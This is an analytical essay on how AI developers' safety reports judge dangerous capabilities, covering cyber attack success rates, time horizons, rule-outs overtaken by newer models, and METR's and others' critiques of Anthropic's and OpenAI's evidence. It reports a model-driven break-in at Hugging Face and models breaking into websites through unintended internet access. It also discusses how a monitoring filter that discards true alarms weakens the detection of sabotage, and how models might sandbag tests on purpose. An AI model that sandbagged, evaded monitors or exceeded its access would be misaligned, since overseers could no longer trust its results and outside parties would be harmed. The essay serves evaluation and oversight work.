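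A count of completed attacks also leaves out how far the failed runs got. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, but it got through an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores each run by how many it reached. Partial scores like these help distinguish a model that is nowhere near completing an attack from one that is getting close. They don't directly measure the chance of finishing, since the last few steps may be much harder than the first 20.

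Success on one network may not carry over to another. AISI considered Doing Life, a 23-step network, similar in overall difficulty to The Last Ones, although every computer in Doing Life ran antivirus software and AISI had disabled some old, insecure protocols there. GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones seven times and never finished Doing Life. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, so Sol's real success rate almost certainly differs between the two. A developer could cite the first result as evidence of a dangerous ability or the second to rule it out, but neither measures the model's success rate against a particular company.

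### Success half the time or four times in five

The choice of success rate also affects time horizons, which METR and AISI use to measure how long a task a model can complete. Task length is the time a human expert would need. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

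The fourfold to sixfold gap that METR found between the two horizons in 2025 is close to what Ord's revised formula predicts. If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is

T × (log 0.8 / log 0.5)^(1/k)

With a constant risk of failure (k = 1), the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, T, and with k = 0.6 it is about 15% of T. Using METR's observed ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of between 80 minutes and two hours. Depending on which success rate it used, a developer could describe that model as able to do a full day's work or at most two hours' work.

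For exploits developed in private, even the 50% horizon understates the length of task a model could help with. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a closely monitored intrusion, but may still be too long if the intrusion has several dangerous stages.

The gap also doesn't last long at the recent rate of progress. Excluding Mythos Preview, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of four to six in about eight to eleven months, and the best model would then complete 80% of the time a task that today's best model completes half the time. This projection assumes that the trend continues and that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same. The second assumption has some support, since AISI estimated in November 2025 that both horizons were doubling every eight months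 in its own cyber tests.

These estimates are least dependable for the most capable models. AISI's main set of cyber tasks contains only six that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token cap, so AISI couldn't tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer tasks. AISI said that without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. METR has also had difficulty with recent models, and did not treat its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

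The task lengths are also uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If the tasks take experts twice as long as AISI thinks, a model's time horizon is double the reported figure. The rate of growth is less sensitive to such errors, provided they affect old and new models alike. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and recalculating with each model left out in turn gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

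### How quickly a new model overtakes a rule-out

OpenAI has three times ruled out a capability and then declared that capability's threshold crossed, twice within about two months and once within eleven weeks.

| Ruled out | Next level reached | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity: GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About two months |
| Critical in cybersecurity: GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 1, 2026 | 54 days |
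| High in self-improvement: GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 75 days |

The table covers only the last rule-out before each threshold, so it exaggerates how quickly rule-outs expire in general. For example, OpenAI also ruled out Critical in cybersecurity for GPT-5.5, and that conclusion applied to the next generation too. The intervals also depend partly on OpenAI's release schedule.

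A new model crossing a threshold doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about the old one. The July rule-out for GPT-5.6 Sol would be wrong if Sol itself could have met the Critical definition with better tools or more attempts. If Sol lacked that ability and Astra, the newer model, gained it, the rule-out was correct.

To tell the two apart, evaluators can give the older model the newer model's tests. Such comparisons suggest that Astra really was more capable than Sol. Astra solved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. OpenAI also reported that on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra ran code of its choosing much more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens.

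That comparison leaves some doubt about Sol, because OpenAI did not report testing it on the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, with the same software and time. If Sol had succeeded under those conditions, the July decision to rule out the capability would have been a mistake, and no one could have learned this from Astra's rating alone.

The evidence for the earlier change is similar. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, or 8 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%, or 12. The newer model was probably better, but luck may have contributed to a difference of only four scenarios.

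The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence of what OpenAI's models could do together, but it doesn't establish that Sol could have done the same alone. It therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had underrated Sol in the card it published the week before the break-in became public. OpenAI initially attributed the attack to a combination of models, including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from August, identifies an internal-only research model of about Sol's size as the main driver. Astra was not involved. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, according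 to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to this level of ability. On September 1 OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to Sol or the prototype by then. It did not say in that announcement whether it had reconsidered either model.

Some delay in recognising a dangerous capability is likely even with honest and careful testing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They placed AI models and tests on a single scale of danger, and assumed that a model always fails tests above its true level and may also fail easier ones because the tests are imperfect. The highest test a model passes can therefore be below its true level but never above it.

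In the simplest version of their model, tests are equally sensitive at every level. If r is that sensitivity and d is how far a model has passed the threshold, the chance that the tests detect the crossing is

1 − e^(−r × d)

The chance of detection is zero when a model crosses the threshold and rises as the model gets further past it. If d is measured in months of typical progress and r is 0.5, tests would detect a model 39% of the time when it is one month past the threshold and 78% of the time when it is three months past. Better tests raise r, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

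The model leaves out false alarms, which matter in practice. A low enough indicative threshold would give a warning before the crossing instead of after it, but it would also lead to restrictions on some AI models that aren't dangerous.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify claiming that a model is safe, similarly recommends a large margin of safety for any argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Its example of a comfortable margin is GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019. Even for GPT-2, it concedes that later improvements in supporting software are hard to rule out as a source of danger.

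Astra was rated Critical 54 days after that rating was ruled out for Sol, which gives some idea of how large a margin would have to be. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, they grow by about a third in 54 days. At that rate, a model just short of a threshold could have a successor past it within the same period. The difference on FrontierCyber was much larger, with Sol solving 15% of the challenges and Astra 38%.

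An outdated rule-out does no harm if the developer tests the next model before anyone gives it dangerous work. The risk is greatest inside the company, where staff may already be using a stronger model while the latest public rule-out covers only a weaker one. OpenAI's research prototype, an internal model that OpenAI described as more capable than Sol, was in that position when it helped break into Hugging Face.

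## How outside evaluators and critics have responded

Most outside criticism of safety reports is about weak evidence. Reviewers often accept the developer's conclusion but think the published evidence is too thin to support it. METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, both took that view of Anthropic's decisions to rule out dangerous capabilities in AI research. Few critics have asked whether a capability should count if the model succeeds only sometimes, though Stein-Perlman did when he objected to scoring single attempts.

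### METR's review of a staff survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Claude model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The main premise was that the model couldn't easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, so Anthropic supported this premise mainly with a survey of 16 employees.

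According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have accurately reported that nobody thought the model was likely to meet the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

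That 50% is the chance that the model has the capability at all, not how often it succeeds. An employee could choose the lowest answer because they are sure the model does a researcher's work well on some days and badly on others, or because they don't know what it could do with better tools. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card, two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three thought it likely to be able to with three months of improvements. Anthropic contacted all five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold,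 or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had seen summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But one-sided follow-up can skew a survey even without pressure, and nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction.

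The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line told employees that the survey was a main input for ruling the stricter safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried about whether employees can make such judgments at all, because its own trials of AI tools had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

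METR's most important objection was to the argument itself. It doubted, as its ratings of the main claims show, that ruling out full automation was enough. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, no researcher's job would be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree with the claim? |
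|---|---|---|
| It is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR agreed with the last claim because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

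Public use is good evidence against a capability that any customer could find by accident, but weaker evidence against one that requires an expensive setup or that a user would keep secret. It also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. The review is somewhat more credible because it sharply criticises Anthropic despite the veto, although outsiders cannot know what METR would have written with full independence.

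### Critics who saw only the published evidence

Greenblatt, who did not have METR's access, had made a similar argument about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He thought the model was very likely below Anthropic's thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure with only the system card. He relied partly on METR's time-horizon results and partly on an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models.

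Anthropic had set two conditions for ruling out dangerous AI research capabilities in Opus 4.5: most of the employees surveyed had to think that the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and most had to think that it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, that would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could. Under Anthropic's conditions, seven of 16 people surveyed could say yes and the capabilities could still be ruled out. With the next model, five of 16 (31%) at first said yes or "likely".

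A majority vote is an especially poor rule when respondents work in different areas. Anthropic asked its staff about researchers in their own field. If Opus 4.6 could have replaced junior researchers in a quarter of those fields, about a quarter of the staff would have said so, and every answer could have been correct. Averaging the answers or taking a vote treats the minority's answers as errors, even though they may describe jobs the model does well.

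Greenblatt also wanted longer tests, built from tasks that take a person a week or two and that Anthropic's junior researchers can "somewhat reliably do". Choosing tasks by what junior researchers can do would help with several of the rule-outs, where readers can't judge a model's reliability because they have no human success rate to compare it with. A model that solves 78% of a set of problems looks unreliable next to a perfect score, but about as reliable as a junior researcher if junior researchers solve 80%.

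Greenblatt found the evidence in other areas thin too. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave no threshold and no argument for its conclusion. Its conclusion on biology seemed to depend mostly on one text-based trial, in which the model came extremely close to the limit. He attributed this partly to Anthropic and partly to the difficulty of the problem. He thought Anthropic was still probably doing a better job than most other companies.

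Opus 4.6 made the problem worse because it passed some of the thresholds that Anthropic had used to rule the capability out. It scored 0.6124 on one internal set of AI research tasks, just above the threshold of 0.6. With an experimental scaffold, it sped up a piece of code for AI chips 427-fold, more than twice its result with the standard setup and well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Some employees said that, with some help, the model sometimes finished week-long entry-level tasks in less than a day.

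Anthropic still ruled the capability out, on the ground that its tests had become too easy to be informative. This is consistent, because a high score on such a test only leaves the question open, although a low score would support a rule-out. But once the scores had passed the thresholds, the tests no longer supported the rule-out, which then rested almost entirely on the survey. Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

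Mowshowitz replied that a developer has to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, not merely consider it unlikely. If Anthropic thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 had crossed it, he argued, the company should have acted as if it had. OpenAI later followed a similar rule when it restricted work on Astra because it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. The rule can be burdensome because a developer can rarely reduce such a chance to zero, so it needs a stated limit. That limit could be "<1%", an option METR suggested for a survey.

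Critics without access can also check how much effort a developer put into a test, if the developer publishes it. In one biology test for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours designing RNA sequences. It gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens. A million tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.1, while two hours of a specialist's time would cost about $300 at $150 an hour. The model may therefore have had a much smaller budget than the human participants. A larger budget might not have changed the result, but Anthropic could find out by raising the limit.

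### Objections to "not consistently"

Anthropic used wording close to "cannot reliably" to describe Opus 4.6's abilities in biology. Its expert testers found the model helpful for reviewing literature and brainstorming, but "not consistently useful for creative or novel biology problem-solving". In a trial, people who used the model did about twice as well as people who didn't. The experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

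Mowshowitz objected that some people would call a doubling of performance substantial help, and he was not very comforted by the finding that none of the plans would work from start to finish. He has a point about "not consistently", because the threshold at the time concerned state programmes with moderate resources, which would have scientists who could throw out the bad ideas. The finding about the plans is a better reason to rule out the capability. If no plan was likely to work, the scientists would have had no complete plan worth keeping, although they might still have combined good parts from several.

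Mowshowitz raised the issue of occasional success again in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models' poor strategic judgment made it unlikely that anyone would get much help with a weapon from a single conversation. He answered that a group might be stuck on only one problem, or a few, and that one conversation could solve it. For a team that already has good judgment, what matters is how likely the model is to solve that one problem.

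The August report also contains a rough calculation in which unreliability lowers the estimated risk without ruling it out. These are the figures that Mowshowitz gives for novel weapons made by well-resourced groups:

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given group makes an attempt | 1–10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1–10% |
| The weapon is then used or released, per decade | 5–20% |

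Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall estimates range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with ten such groups.

Mowshowitz asked how many attempts each group could make, and whether the chance of success might depend on how much the AI helped. Both answers could change the result substantially. If each attempt has a 10% chance and a group can make three independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 27%. That would raise the top estimate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 18. But a new biological weapon takes years to develop, so most groups may not manage three independent attempts. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic's figures for deliberate or accidental release were too low.

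Publishing such a calculation lets critics dispute a particular number. A reader who disagrees with a sentence such as "the model is not consistently useful" cannot work out how much the disagreement matters.

### Relying on detection

Anthropic also uses a version of the argument that failed attempts have bad consequences for whoever makes them, but applies it to sabotage by the models themselves rather than misuse by customers. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model would have to think about sabotage so much to succeed even once that Anthropic's monitoring would catch it at least once.

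This argument depends on how often the monitoring works, and its record is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The August report also gives measurements of the monitoring system, in which a first stage flags suspicious behaviour and a second filters out false alarms before staff review the most worrying cases. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the true ones. If that happened in practice, staff would never see most of the genuine warnings. Under the simple detection model applied earlier to cyberattacks, if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, cutting the chance of detection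 per failure from 80% to 40% raises the chance of succeeding before detection from about 12% to 22%.

These numbers weaken any claim that a model would certainly be caught before it succeeded at sabotage. They don't prove that sabotage is likely, because a model would also need a reason to attempt it, and Anthropic considers severe misalignment across a broad range of situations very unlikely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

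### Failures that may be deliberate

A model could also fail a dangerous-capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raised this possibility for the GPT-6.2 models, whose scores on OpenAI's tests for High capability in biology fell slightly. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, though he wasn't confident, and he didn't claim that they had sandbagged. A small drop could easily be due to chance or to training that makes a model more cautious. OpenAI already treats both models as High in biology, so the drop didn't change that rating.

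The possibility that a model fails on purpose affects how evaluators should score repeated attempts. Suppose a model can always do a task but deliberately fails nine times out of ten. Its average score would be 10%, and a developer might conclude that it can't do the task reliably. Twenty attempts would have an 88% chance of including at least one success, which would show that it has the ability. Scoring the best attempt is therefore more robust against intermittent sandbagging than averaging. Neither method helps if the model deliberately fails every time. Evaluators then need evidence from other methods, such as training the model on the task or examining its internal workings.

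### What outside testers measure and what they endorse

Developers often include outside test results in their system cards, and readers may mistake these for approval of the developer's conclusion. Outside evaluators of recent models differ considerably in how they report success and in how far their conclusions go beyond the results.

| Evaluator | How it reports success | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
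| METR | Length of task completed 50% or 80% of the time | Agreed with Anthropic on Opus 4.6, and with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in self-improvement |
| AISI | Completed runs out of ten, and how far the other runs got | Describes the model's abilities and how they are changing |
| Irregular | Average success rate, and challenges solved at least once | Describes what the model could do for an attacker |

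METR's 50% time horizon sets a lower bar than requiring dependable success, but a much higher one than counting any success. Readers can make their own calculations from AISI's counts, and they can use Irregular's two figures to tell whether a low average comes from inconsistency or from challenges the model never solves.

Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit serious flaws in popular products but was unreliable at complete operations. A developer could cite these findings as evidence for or against dangerous capability. Irregular did not say whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI had to decide whether the threshold concerned exploiting such flaws or carrying out complete operations.

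METR's agreement carries more weight because METR examined the developer's argument and said where it disagreed. But METR will find it harder to do this for stronger models. Its view of Opus 4.6 relied substantially on its own test results, and it limited that view to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The Decoder reported in May that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If its tests stop distinguishing between strong models, METR will have only the kind of developer evidence that it found inadequate.

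### What developers have changed

One change is clearly linked to outside criticism. On May 8, METR (2026) published a summary of its original review, which criticised Anthropic for counting the missing survey answer as a negative one. At the same time, it wrote an updated review without that criticism, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report in response. METR had also written two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, one for the document it first received and one for a revised draft.

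Anthropic also began to publish more kinds of evidence about AI research. During METR's review of the February report, Anthropic privately gave METR examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6 and results from a capability index, which METR considered meaningful evidence of lower risk. The system card for Mythos Preview included examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research staff, the model's position on a capability index, and the results of a staff survey. Anthropic was already collecting this kind of evidence, so the decision to publish it may have had nothing to do with METR's review.

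In August, Anthropic added a test with a stated mark. CoBench, as Mowshowitz describes it, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have solved in the past. Anthropic thinks that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. The results so far are:

- Mythos 5: 50.3%
- Mythos Preview: 54.8%
- Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally: 62.8%

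Readers can see that Model 2 is 22 points short of the threshold, but they can't make the same comparison for OpenAI's debugging test because OpenAI hasn't published its threshold. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, so the model's 54.8% score comes from problems that it solved inconsistently or not at all. If "reliably" meant in at least 80% of attempts, Mythos Preview's success rate on each remaining problem was below 80%, so it must have solved at least 68% of them some of the time to average 54.8%. Part of its shortfall was therefore inconsistency, and a researcher who could test each suggested cause would get more help from the model than the average implies.

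Anthropic has changed its thresholds as well as its tests. In the August report, it describes the AI research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, as a potential early warning of a much greater acceleration. Waiting for a model that can fully replace the research staff fits poorly with that purpose, because an early warning should be easy to trigger.

Anthropic gave unreliability more weight when it changed its threshold for novel weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic as saying that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift (real help beyond what they could get otherwise) but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have found it much harder to make both claims under the old wording. This doesn't show why Anthropic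 changed the wording, and there are good reasons to prefer a more specific threshold. Mowshowitz considered substitution a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worried that Anthropic would overlook other ways a model could help.

He expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. He would prefer them to honour the original wording even when the result seems silly, because an if-then commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. A company under pressure to release a model is badly placed to judge whether its own rule has become too strict.

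Outside reviewers could test such a judgment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to choose them, when to give them access and what their reviews should contain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports. Mowshowitz and The Next Web note that it had not requested one for the August report, the first to apply the reworded thresholds.
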